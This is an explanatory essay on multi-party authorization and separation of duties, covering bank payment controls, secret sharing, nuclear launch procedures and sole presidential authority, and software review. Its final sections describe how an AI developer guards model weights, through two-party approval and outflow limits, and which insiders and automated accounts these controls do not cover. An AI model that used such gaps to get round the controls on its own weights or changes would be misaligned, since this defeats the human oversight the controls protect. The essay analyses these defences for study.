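# Multi-party authorization and separation of duties against manipulated insiders

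## What is a second approver meant to stop?

Multi-party authorization is any rule under which an action needs the consent of two or more people. Banks use such rules for large payments, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and software companies for changes to live systems. The rules are meant to stop anyone from carrying out a dangerous action alone, whether out of greed, fear, error or conviction. Village warehouse keepers in the ancient Middle East recorded each farmer's deposit with tokens sealed in a clay envelope, and broke the seal in front of a witness. Ross Anderson suggests in *Banking and Bookkeeping*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), that this may be the oldest known security protocol. Pedersen (2017), in *Two-Person Control*, a historical review for the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, traces the modern practice to the protection of financial assets,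 well before there were missiles to guard.

Suppose a clerk in a company's finance department can enter a payee and an amount and wire $5 million without anyone else's agreement. A fraudster who wants the money only has to manipulate the clerk. If the bank will not move the money until a manager also agrees, the clerk becomes the requester, the person who starts the action, and the manager becomes an approver, a person whose consent the rules require. The manager might notice an unfamiliar account number and compare it with earlier invoices or call the supplier. The fraudster now has to get past two people, and the clerk has to give a reason that the manager will accept.

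A second approver adds protection only to the extent that what misleads the first does not also mislead the second. If a forged invoice fools a clerk, a manager who looks only at that invoice will probably make the same mistake.

Requiring a second approver makes sense when a later audit would catch fraud too late to recover the money. Anderson describes internal controls as a sequence of prevention, detection and recovery, in which each stage matters more when the others are weak. Cashiers can easily take cash, so banks count it every day. But a corrupt bank guarantee, in which one bank promises to cover a loan made by another, may come to light only when the borrower defaults, long after the money has gone, so it is worth requiring two managers to approve any guarantee at the start. Large transfers are somewhat similar, because US companies that fail to notice a fraudulent payment by the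 following day usually have no redress.

### Four ways of dividing authority

Under a two-person rule, which banks call dual control, two authorized people must be present and act together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *two-person control* requires continuous surveillance by at least two authorized people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures. A second person who cannot tell a correct procedure from a wrong one adds little protection. The rule also covers honest mistakes. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the US Air Force's stated goal, which is to keep anyone acting alone from mishandling a nuclear weapon by mistake or doing something forbidden to it.

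Separation of duties gives different people different steps of one process. NIST's *Separation of Duty (SOD)* gives the example that whoever authorizes a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Corporate purchasing involves more steps. A line manager decides to buy something, a purchasing clerk raises the order, a store clerk records the delivery, an accounts clerk matches the invoice against both records, and an accounts manager signs the cheque. A dishonest line manager who wants the company to pay for goods that never arrived needs a false delivery record from the store clerk. The people in this process see different evidence, whereas two managers approving one payment may see the same screen. Anderson considers such functional separation often more important than shared control, because it divides know-how as well as access.

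NIST treats the two-person rule as a "dynamic" form of separation of duty, in which any authorized user may act first and any other authorized user may act second. A "static" rule fixes in advance which roles the same person may never hold together.

NIST's *split knowledge* describes dividing a secret so that separate people or teams each control one part and none of them knows the whole. For example, two guards might each know half of a vault's combination. Neither can open the vault alone, however strong the motive, whereas a two-person rule that exists only on paper depends on people obeying it. But splitting the combination doesn't require either guard to ask why the other wants the vault open.

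A quorum, or m-of-n rule, accepts the consent of any m out of n named approvers. Its attraction is that work can go on when somebody is ill or unreachable. Doing this with physical locks is hopeless for groups of any size: if any six of eleven scientists are to be able to open a cabinet, and no five, the cabinet needs 462 locks and each scientist 252 keys. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, replaced the locks with algebra. In the simplest case, where any two people suffice, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one other point on the line. Two points determine the line and so the secret. One point leaves every value of the secret equally likely. For a threshold of k people the line becomes a curve, a polynomial of degree k − 1, which k points determine and k − 1 do not. (The actual scheme uses arithmetic modulo a prime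 number, which makes "equally likely" exact.)

Shamir's example was a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signing key, and any three cards produce a signature, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. Shamir also showed how to weight the shares by rank, with three for the president, two for each vice-president and one for everyone else. The president can then sign alone, which is convenient but means that someone who manipulates the president does not need to manipulate anyone else.

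### Early statements in computing

Roger Needham, a British computer scientist, pointed out in 1973 that the logic of the two-key lock applies to computers. By 1975 the idea was known in computer security as separation of privilege. The rationale was that different people, organizations or programs can hold the two keys, so a single accident, deception or betrayal is not enough to open the lock. The models were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

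A second approver was thus meant from the beginning to stop deception, among other threats. But a single lie can still defeat this protection if a fraudster tells it to both approvers and both believe it.

In 1987 Dave Clark, a computer scientist, and Dave Wilson, an accountant, turned commercial bookkeeping practice into a formal security model. Their model protects integrity, meaning that records stay correct and nobody alters them improperly, whereas military models of the time dealt mainly with secrecy. Users can change protected data only through approved procedures, such as a transfer that debits one account and credits another by the same amount. Each permission names a person, a procedure and the data that person may use it on, and together the permissions must enforce an appropriate separation of duties. Every change leaves an entry in a log that users can add to but not rewrite.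 Only security officers may edit the permissions.

This last rule protects the others because, as Anderson notes, a system administrator might create two shadow users who together authorize a large payment.

The Clark and Wilson model requires an "appropriate" separation of duties but doesn't define one, which is the hard part, and Anderson found little systematic help in the accounting literature either. The model also checks that the books balance, not that a payment is right. If the clerk and the manager both approve $5 million for a fraudster's account, the books still balance. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that enforced a sensible separation of duties but broke the model's rules.

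### Malicious, coerced, deceived, persuaded

A manipulated insider is someone with legitimate access who has been deceived, persuaded, bribed or threatened into serving another person's aim. The second approver's task varies considerably with the method used.

Malicious insiders knowingly do wrong, for their own ends or for a bribe. A password-reset clerk at HSBC conspired with outsiders to change the password to AT&T's account, and the group moved more than $20 million to offshore companies.

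Coerced insiders also know that what they are doing is wrong, but they do it out of fear. Pedersen describes two British cases. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, only two guards had the means to open the vault. A malicious insider had told the robbers who they were, and the robbers doused both with flammable liquid to make them give in. In Belfast in 2004, a gang seized the homes of two Northern Bank officials who both held vault keys, and made them help empty the vault of £26.5 million after closing time. The need for two keyholders did not prevent these crimes, but it made them harder to organize, since the Belfast gang had to take over two households in one night. It may prevent cruder attempts. According to Anderson, the better-run banks present such controls to their staff as protection against blackmail and kidnapping, because there is less point in threatening someone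 who cannot act alone.

Deceived insiders act on false information. Between 2013 and 2015 the fraudster Feezan Hameed stole at least £113 million from business customers of Lloyds Bank. Two corrupt bank employees picked out companies with large account balances. Hameed then telephoned the owner or financial controller, posed as the bank, and read out a few recent transactions to make this convincing. He asked for a security code, which the victim supplied in the belief that this was a security check. The code released a batch of payments Hameed had already set up. In *Design for Least Privilege*, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues argue that even well-intentioned people, including their fellow engineers at Google, mistype commands, lose control of their accounts and fall for phishing emails, so a company should limit what any of them can do alone.

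An insider who has been sincerely persuaded may have every fact right. Suppose that over several months someone convinces a company's treasurer that the company should put its reserves in a particular fund. The treasurer knows where the money is going and wants it to go there.

Official guidance mostly addresses malicious insiders. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* states that malicious collusion between two or more people is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. The federal wording reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* refers to reducing the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", and NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder. This reasoning is sound for malicious insiders, because a thief who needs a partner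 has to reveal the plan to a colleague, who may report it.

Deceived and persuaded insiders have no guilty plan to reveal. They can openly and calmly ask the second approver for help, vouch for the request, and pass on the false story or the argument in good faith. If the approver then agrees, the two have not colluded, because neither set out to defeat the check. Fear of exposure deters a thief but not these insiders, so the check depends entirely on the approver's own judgment.

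However, honest insiders also answer an approver's questions honestly, which can help expose the manipulation. If the approver asks the deceived clerk where the new account number came from, the clerk will say it came from an email, and a call to the supplier's usual number may settle the matter. The persuaded treasurer is a harder case because there may be no false fact to find. The approver has to weigh the argument afresh, and has probably heard it from a trusted colleague who believes it.

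### The arithmetic if approvers are independent

Suppose an attacker has already won over the requester and has a probability p of winning over any given approver. Suppose also that success or failure with one approver makes success with another no more or less likely (the independence assumption). If the rule requires approval from all n approvers, the attacker succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.01, the attacker succeeds 1 time in 100 against one approver, 1 in 10,000 against two, and 1 in a million against three.

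The value of 0.01 is only an illustration. For scale, banks in the English-speaking world used to sack about 1% of their staff each year, typically for minor embezzlement, and Anderson reports that nobody found an effective way to predict which employees would become dishonest. That figure covers only the dishonesty that banks discovered. The share of other employees who would yield to a skilled and patient approach could be much higher.

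A quorum changes the calculation because the attacker can fail with some approvers and still succeed. Suppose a rule accepts any two of five approvers, and the attacker has a chance p = 0.2 of winning over each. The chance of winning over none is 0.8^5, or about 33%, and the chance of winning over exactly one is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8^4, or about 41%. The attacker wins over at least two in the remaining 26% of cases, compared with 20% for a single fixed approver. Requiring two signatures can therefore be weaker than requiring one if the attacker can keep asking different approvers. Requiring three of the five reduces the attacker's chance to about 6%.

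| Rule | Attacker succeeds at p = 0.01 | Attacker succeeds at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed approver | 1 in 100 | 20% |
| Two fixed approvers | 1 in 10,000 | 4% |
| Any two of five | about 1 in 1,000 | 26% |
| Any three of five | about 1 in 100,000 | 6% |

Requiring any two of five approvers is safer than requiring one fixed approver as long as p is below about 13%. Above that, the attacker gains more from having extra people to target than they lose from needing a second signature. Requiring any three of five is ten times safer than requiring two fixed approvers when p is 1%, but slightly less safe when p is 20%. A quorum that works well against ordinary dishonesty may therefore work poorly against a very persuasive attacker.

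These quorum figures also assume that an approver who refuses doesn't report the attempt, so the attacker can try the next one. Reporting can matter as much as the number of approvers. If every refusal led to a report that stopped the transfer, the attacker would have to succeed with the first two people approached. The chance of success against any two of five would then be 4%, the same as against two fixed approvers. If half of the refusals led to such a report, it would be about 10%.

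Raising m, the number of required signatures, also makes legitimate actions easier to block. If three of five approvers must sign, it takes three refusals to block an action. If there are two fixed approvers and both must sign, either one can block every action, and wrongful refusals cause harm too.

All of these numbers are calculated by multiplying probabilities as if the approvers were independent. That is valid only if the attacker's chance with the second approver is still p after the first has given in. A forged invoice that both approvers read, or a colleague whom both trust, is enough to raise that chance.

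## How do two-person rules work in nuclear command, and where do they stop?

The US Air Force, which operates the country's land-based nuclear missiles and its bombers, calls its two-person rule the "two-person concept". The current rules are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), an instruction last changed in April 2022. *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (Wellerstein and Kelly, 2018) quotes the 2013 version that this instruction replaced, which was meant to prevent all mishandling by one person. The current version is meant only to "minimize and detect opportunities" for it. This aim is weaker but more realistic, because two people working side by side can both miss the same mistake.

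Each member of a two-person team must be certified under the program that vets nuclear staff, fully trained, and assigned to the particular task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act promptly. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and a guard who controls entry to an area may not count as the partner of someone inside it. Anyone who notices a wrong step must immediately act to stop it and then report it.

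A no-lone zone is a place that nobody may enter alone. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon, whether or not anyone touched it. But a team member may use a lavatory inside the zone alone if nothing in there gives access to the weapon and at least two qualified people stay together outside.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), commanders may depart from safety rules, including the two-person rule, in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies, and the unit must report what happened to its weapons safety office. Even in an emergency, commanders may not use a nuclear weapon before an authentic order arrives.

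During maintenance, a single qualified person may watch the door of a launch center after technicians have removed its sensitive parts. The door has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations. In one version, the guard knows one and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also closes the door with a numbered wire seal, and confirms the number with someone at another site both when attaching the seal and when breaking it. This check helps against a manipulated insider because the person at the other site has not heard whatever the guard and the technicians may have been told.

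### Launching a Minuteman missile

The Minuteman III is the US land-based intercontinental missile. Each squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers, who work in underground launch control centers. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would follow a president's order:

1. The Pentagon's command center converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long. It contains the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes, and codes that unlock the missiles.
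2. Each crew opens a locked safe and compares the authentication codes in the message with those on a sealed card.
3. If the codes match, the crew enters the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and unlocks the missiles.
4. At the set time, both officers turn their launch controls together. This counts as one vote.
5. Votes from two of the five crews launch the missiles.

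The missiles can leave as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall them.

Both officers take part in checking the codes. In the older Minuteman II procedure, according to the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, the commander read the codes aloud and the deputy verified and repeated each one. The two launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. In the modernized centers, the officers sit side by side and must turn four launch keys, according to the encyclopedia article *Missile launch control center*. Wiese, in *The myth of the big red button*, an article from a missile wing's public affairs office, describes the four controls as one key and three "cooperative" switches. Either arrangement requires four hands, which prevents one person from launching alone, as the distance between the switches did before.

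The requirement for a second crew protects against coercion as well as malice. The gang that robbed the Northern Bank in Belfast had to control two officials, whereas someone trying to force an unauthorized launch would have to control four officers in two underground centers and have valid codes.

The voting system also makes it hard for crews to stop a launch. Because two votes are enough to launch, four of the five crews would have to withhold theirs. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the chance that at least four refused would be 6/32, or about 19%. If each had a 20% chance, it would be about 0.7%. Wiese presents this as intentional, since several centers can override one that tries to block an authorized launch. An aircraft can also launch the missiles by radio if all the crews are compromised.

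Two-person rules in nuclear command differ from a company's rule for large payments, where a single refusal usually stops the transfer. Nuclear forces have to prevent unauthorized launches and also guarantee authorized ones. The second requirement limits how much power any approver below the president can have.

### Locks and split codes

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or firing a weapon without an authorized code. In an early version, two custodians connected a portable decoder to the weapon by cable and entered a four-digit code, of which each knew only two digits. The switch inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock.

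Splitting the code this way protects it less than Shamir's secret sharing, in which one share alone reveals nothing about the secret. An outsider faced 10,000 possible codes, but a custodian who knew two digits faced only 100. The split would have been much weaker if the lock had allowed unlimited guesses.

The US military strongly opposed the locks at first. According to the encyclopedia article *Permissive action link*, engineers at Sandia called the device a "proscribed action link" until military leaders objected that "proscribed" means prohibited. A lock meant to stop a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one whose code has not arrived. Air Force doctrine still describes the underlying difficulty as a "usability paradox": an enemy must believe that the United States can use its weapons quickly, but no individual or fault should be able to set one off.

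President Kennedy overruled the objections in June 1962. The White House order, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), committed the government to buying locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, for both US and allied forces. It did not cover weapons elsewhere.

A lock of this kind lets whoever holds the code permit or forbid the weapon's use from a distance. Two officers who have been bribed or deceived can't fire a locked weapon unless someone gives them the code. But every crew receives the unlocking codes in the same message. If a false order contained valid codes, each crew would find that it matched the card in its safe, so adding more crews would not help.

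The procedures also may not have worked as well as intended. Bruce Blair, a missile officer who later campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, told the journalist Ron Rosenbaum that he had found a way to launch at least 150 missiles without authorization. Rosenbaum reports this in the Slate article *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) but doesn't explain the method.

### An authentic order may still be a bad one

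The crews check whether an order is authentic, but they have almost no way to check whether it is lawful or wise. Knight-Boyle points out that officers underground do not know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is under way. They presume that orders reaching them through the chain of command are legal. Similarly, under the Air Force's safety rules, targeting data that arrive through national command channels count as valid on receipt for design purposes.

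Training reinforces this. In 2018, Ana Garzon, an Air Force captain who worked with launch codes, told the makers of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Underground Missile Dwellers* that carrying out a launch would be "automatic": "We're not even going to have to think about it."

Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to be a missile officer, ran into this limit in 1973. After a class, he asked the instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* recounts that Hering had assumed there were "some sort of checks and balances" to stop one man from launching on a whim.

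The Air Force removed Hering from the course. He told a board of inquiry that his oath required him to carry out only lawful orders, and that he was not seeking to disobey them. The Air Force held that he had no "need to know" how to tell whether an order was lawful. Hering answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". The board recommended his discharge, and after two years of appeals he had to leave the service. He became a truck driver and later a counselor. Decades later, he told Rosenbaum that he would ask the question again.

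The Air Force had a practical reason for its answer, because an enemy might doubt that the United States could retaliate in time if every crew demanded proof that the president was sane. But the two-person concept requires a partner who can recognize an unauthorized procedure, and when Hering asked how he could recognize an unlawful order, the Air Force gave him no way to do so.

### The president needs nobody's consent

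The Congressional Research Service states that only the president can authorize the use of US nuclear weapons, and that neither military leaders nor Congress need to agree. The president would normally confer with advisers, choose from prepared strike options, and then read out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves that the speaker is the president, but not that the president hasn't been deceived or persuaded by a bad argument.

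The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains that the secretary of defense does not have to agree to a president's order to use nuclear weapons, though many people believe otherwise. It traces the present arrangement to August 10, 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when President Truman, disturbed by the civilian deaths, ordered that no further bomb be dropped on Japan without his express authority. The National Security Council made presidential control a formal policy in 1948. Truman saw control by one person as a restraint because it kept the weapons from generals who might use them too readily. Lawyers only later justified it by citing the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

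Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain each needed the other's consent to use the bomb against a third party. The two governments had weakened this requirement to "prior consultation" by early 1946 and ended the agreement in 1948. In the Soviet Union, a committee, the Politburo, held the power to authorize use. A second government has its own advisers and interests, so it is more independent than an official whom the president appoints. But committee members who depend on the same leader or intelligence report may not be very independent of each other.

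The senior officers at the Pentagon's command center and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, are best placed to question a US president's order for a nuclear strike. They see the warning data and would have some idea of why the order came. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president called without warning to order a strike, he would ask what was happening and why they were having the conversation. The command center could also bring other advisers into the call. If no missiles were on the way, the officers would not have to hurry.

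Kehler thinks it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order. Military law obliges them to refuse illegal orders, but it also allows severe punishment for refusing legal ones, including death in wartime. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultation and changes to the order more often than to refusal. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that a presidential order to use nuclear weapons would be lawful because domestic law doesn't constrain this power.

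Whether a strike is legal can also depend on a prediction of its effects. Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans, but that someone would have to show the lawyers it would have that effect. If the president and the lawyers rely on the same mistaken estimate, legal review may not catch the error.

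Officials have sometimes improvised a second check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behavior, told commanders to check with him or the secretary of state before acting on a nuclear order. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked officers to call him if they received such an order. Neither man had the authority to veto an order, and officers would not have had to wait for their approval. Milley later described himself as part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

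### Proposals to require a second consent

In 2017 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, proposed requiring two certifications for a nuclear order. The secretary of defense would certify that the order was valid, meaning it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this. The requirement would not apply while the country was under enemy attack. Betts and Waxman wanted officers to have clear legal backing for refusing an order, because they thought military disobedience was unreliable without it.

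Their plan separates duties as well as requiring consent, because the two officials would answer different questions. But neither would have to decide whether a lawful strike was wise, so a president who had been talked into a disastrous but legal strike could still obtain both certifications.

Several bills in Congress have similar aims. One from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, reintroduced in January 2025, would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike. Representative Scott Peters introduced another in May 2025 that would require the secretary of defense to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. The Congressional Research Service also lists a bill that would require the secretary to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war. Notification would not give Congress a veto, but it might create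 time for objections.

Opponents say requiring a second official's consent would take too long. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and those from submarines in perhaps half that time. Detection and launch would take up part of that time, so a president might have less than ten minutes to decide. If the second official were dead or unreachable, or disagreed, the country might be unable to respond. An enemy who knew this might be less afraid to attack.

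This is a strong objection to requiring consent for retaliation, but a much weaker one to a rule that covers only first strikes, because Kehler's account shows that a president who starts the conversation need not decide in ten minutes. The harder problem is distinguishing a first strike from retaliation. Knight-Boyle asks who would determine that "conditions of enemy attack" exist, and whether an argument about this could confuse the chain of command when an attack seemed imminent. A president who wanted to avoid the consent requirement would also have a reason to claim that an attack was imminent.

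Letting an unelected official block the commander in chief also raises constitutional objections, and Knight-Boyle doubts that such a veto would survive in court. Knight-Boyle also doubts that a secretary of defense would be much of a check on the president who appointed them. Congress is more independent but slower. Allowing any one of several officials to give the second consent would help if some were unreachable, but a president could then look for the most compliant one.

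Another approach is to give the president more time. Former defense secretary William Perry and policy analyst Tom Collina recommend taking land-based missiles off alert, so that nobody can launch them within minutes of a warning. Weaver objects that Minuteman guidance systems often fail when technicians switch them back on, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. More time would let more people question a false warning, but the president could still ignore them.

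Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist, and that only eliminating them would remove the risk. That seems too pessimistic about first strikes. Requiring a second person's consent to those would be feasible, even if the requirement's legal boundaries were disputed. But Knight-Boyle is probably right that Congress is unlikely to pass such a law and that presidents will not willingly limit their own power.

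US policy currently requires human control over nuclear decisions but not a second decision-maker. In February 2026 a senior defense official told *The Washington Post* that there must be "a human in the loop" on all decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons, and that no policy under consideration would hand the decision to AI (reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*). A president deciding alone satisfies this policy. The policy also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice that reach the president. The Pentagon is now replacing many parts of a warning and communications network of perhaps 250 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

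## How do banks, software teams and AI developers divide authority?

Banks, software companies and AI developers can usually hold an action for hours or days while a second person looks into it, and that person can refuse. A missile crew, by contrast, has minutes to act and nobody to ask why. The harder task for banks and companies is giving the second person information to check beyond what the first person supplied.

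### One payment

Suppose a corporate customer asks its bank to wire $400,000 to a new supplier. A bank employee enters the payee, account number and amount. The payment waits in a queue until a second employee, whose login can release payments but not create them, checks the entry against the customer's instruction. The next day a third employee, who can neither create nor release payments, reconciles the accounts by comparing the bank's ledger with the statement from the bank that received the money and following up any difference.

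The FDIC, which insures US bank deposits, explains in its examiners' manual (*Internal Routine and Controls*, 2004) that when two or more people or departments take part in a transaction, the work of one serves as proof of the other's accuracy. Ideally, no one person dominates any transaction. But as in Clark and Wilson's model, this proves only that the records agree, which they will even if they are all based on a forged customer instruction.

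A call-back check adds evidence from outside these records. An employee who did not take the request telephones the customer and asks them to confirm the payee and amount. The employee uses a number already on file, because one given in the request might belong to the fraudster. A call-back would probably have exposed Feezan Hameed's thefts from Lloyds customers, who did not know that their security codes were releasing payments. It would not help a customer whose treasurer believes a forged invoice, because the treasurer would confirm the payment.

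Banks also set approval limits that rise with rank. For example, a supervisor might release payments of up to $50,000, a manager up to $1 million, and two executives together anything larger. This saves senior people's attention for the payments where a mistake costs most. A fraudster can try to stay under a limit by splitting the money, since 21 payments of $49,000 come to more than $1 million. The bank can counter this by applying the limit to each payee's daily total. Limits also give senior people more power to act alone, as Shamir's weighted shares did for a company president, so a fraudster gains more by deceiving a manager than a supervisor. *OM-8.2.48* in the Central Bank of Bahrain's rulebook lists clear approval authorities, monitoring of risk limits and regular reconciliation as controls banks should have in addition to dual control and segregation of duties.

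Banks use joint custody for vaults, reserve cash and blank drafts. Two employees are equally accountable for the contents, and each holds one of two keys or half of a combination. They open the vault and count the cash together, so neither can later blame the other for a shortage in a count they both signed. Ordinary staffing can undermine this arrangement, because a deputy who covers for one holder in March and the other in July learns both halves of the combination. Careful banks therefore appoint separate deputies for each half and change the combination when a holder moves to another job.

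### Two weeks away from the desk

Most of these checks cover one transaction at a time. A clerk who has paid a fake supplier every month for a year may have passed all of them, but somebody who took over the clerk's whole job might find the pattern odd.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996) asks banks to keep employees in sensitive posts, such as trading and wire transfer, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks while another employee processes their daily work. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after illegal activities had caused large trading losses. It remains current, and a revision in October 2025 only removed references to reputational risk.

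Required absences can expose internal fraud because most such frauds need the offender's constant presence. Someone who hides a missing sum with false entries may have to keep making new ones and answer any queries before a colleague does. The absence must therefore be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The bank must also cut off the employee's remote access, and colleagues must not carry out the absent employee's instructions. Managers can grant exceptions, but they should document them and inform the internal auditors. Smaller banks may continuously rotate assignments instead.

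The ban on instructions is especially useful against deception. A deceived clerk has no reason to hide the monthly payment and might call the replacement to explain why it is fine. Without that call, the replacement sees an unfamiliar supplier and has to find out who it is. Under the guidance, banks should also consider both employees with authority to execute transactions and those who can "influence or cause" them, which would include a persuasive colleague with no signing power.

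However, requiring clerks to take time off does little against a single large theft, because the fraudster needs nothing more from the clerk once the money is gone.

### One software change

Software teams keep their code in a repository, which records every version. One line of versions, usually called the main branch, holds the code that will go into the product. The team can make this a protected branch, so the system rejects any change that hasn't gone through the required steps.

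An engineer who wants to alter a login page, for example, works on a separate copy and then proposes the change. The system shows which lines the engineer added and removed. A colleague reads them, asks questions, and approves the change or sends it back. Automated tests run the new code and block the change if the code fails. Once the change enters the protected branch, a build system turns the code into a release, so the engineer can't add unreviewed code from a laptop.

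Persuasion cannot change the result of an automated test. But tests cover only the problems that somebody thought of, and an engineer may be able to weaken a test in the same proposal as the change that would have failed it. The reviewer therefore has to read changes to the tests as carefully as changes to the product.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, is an industry standard that lets users of software judge how its producers made it. Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, added rules for source code. At the highest of its four levels, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted persons, either the author and a reviewer or two reviewers, to agree to every change in a protected branch. A trusted person is a human whom the organization has authorized to propose and approve changes. Other people may comment on a change, but their approval doesn't count.

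Several details prevent cheating. Approval applies to the final version, so an author can't get consent for a harmless change and then add a harmful line. It also applies to only one branch, so code that reviewers accepted for an experimental branch needs a new review before it can move to the main one. The system must clearly show reviewers what accepting the change would do. Reviewers *should* cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, but no system can verify that they thought about them.

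Administrators can change the security rules, and SLSA deals with this mainly through disclosure. The system must record which controls applied to each version. If somebody switches off the review requirement for an afternoon, the team can claim continuous review only from the next version after switching it back on, and a customer who checks the records can see the gap. Administrators may delete history only for legal or privacy reasons, and SLSA recommends, but does not require, that the system make them involve a second trusted person.

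### Access to live systems

Code review is little use if an engineer can log in to a live server and change it by hand. Many companies therefore remove standing access. An engineer who needs to repair a database must request access for that task, give a reason, and get a colleague's approval. The access expires after a set time, perhaps an hour.

Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues identify a weakness in this arrangement. In a large company, the requester and the approver usually work on similar computers under the same central management. An attacker who can take over one can probably take over the other and approve the request too, without deceiving anyone. They propose that people authorize sensitive requests from a separate, well-protected device such as a phone.

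An engineer may need to act before anyone can approve the change, for example when a payment service fails at three in the morning, or when the approval system itself is broken. Emergency access, often called "break-glass" access after the glass over a fire alarm, lets an engineer on duty bypass the check. The system immediately alerts other people and records what the engineer does, and someone uninvolved reviews the record afterwards. The Google engineers advise limiting this power to the team responsible for the service, monitoring every use closely, and testing the mechanism regularly to make sure it works.

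Emergency access suits actions that the company can reverse, such as restarting a server, much better than copying confidential data. A later review can lead to repairs, but it can't make stolen data secret again. Emergency access also gives a manipulator a reason to invent an emergency. Under a similar limit in the US Air Force's nuclear rules, no emergency justifies using a weapon without an authentic order.

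### Access to an AI model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A thief could run it without the developer's monitoring or safeguards, and the developer could not get the copy back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organization RAND, defines five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand the most capable states.

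In October 2024, Anthropic planned to end persistent, high-privilege access to the weights of its Claude models. The plan, listed on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), combined multi-party authorization with mandatory review of production code. By May 2025, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025), an employee who needed access had to use a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expired automatically. The company also required extra reviews of some changes to repositories containing security infrastructure and assigned critical files in them to designated teams.

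The stated aim of two-party control was to reduce the chance that one compromised account would expose the weights, which is a narrower aim than stopping a manipulated employee. Anthropic did not require its security standard to withstand "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. This includes anyone who can make a request under the two-party rule. The rule still makes theft harder for them because they need a colleague's approval, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections were sufficient against them.

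The exclusion remained in February 2026, when Anthropic wrote in a risk report that defending against sophisticated insiders and state attackers would take investment "beyond what we've currently achieved". The company still required a second employee to approve requests for access to model weights, and it made users of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour.

The report also describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. These limits could still help if two-party control fails because both employees believe the same false story. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take more than 18 days to leave, which would give security staff time to notice. The limit protects the company only if the same two employees cannot also raise it.

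*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (late August 2026) reports that Anthropic has since reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. An automated account with standing access can reach the weights without a second employee's approval each time.

### Who approves changes to the safeguards?

Decisions about whether a model is safe enough involve more senior people. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a designated safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve each risk report and any development or deployment plans that depend on it. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that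 other companies' models already create much of the risk, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

The chief executive and the safety official are less independent than two signatures might suggest, because they read the same report and the official works for the company the chief executive runs. The policy partly compensates by giving at least 200 employees the unredacted report and letting staff report violations anonymously. In some cases it also requires a review by outsiders with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to anyone there. These reviewers can publish their disagreements, but the company does not need their consent.

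For AI that can automate research, the policy recommends much stricter controls across the industry. Even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe, and the restrictions should cover everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

### When AI writes the change and AI reviews it

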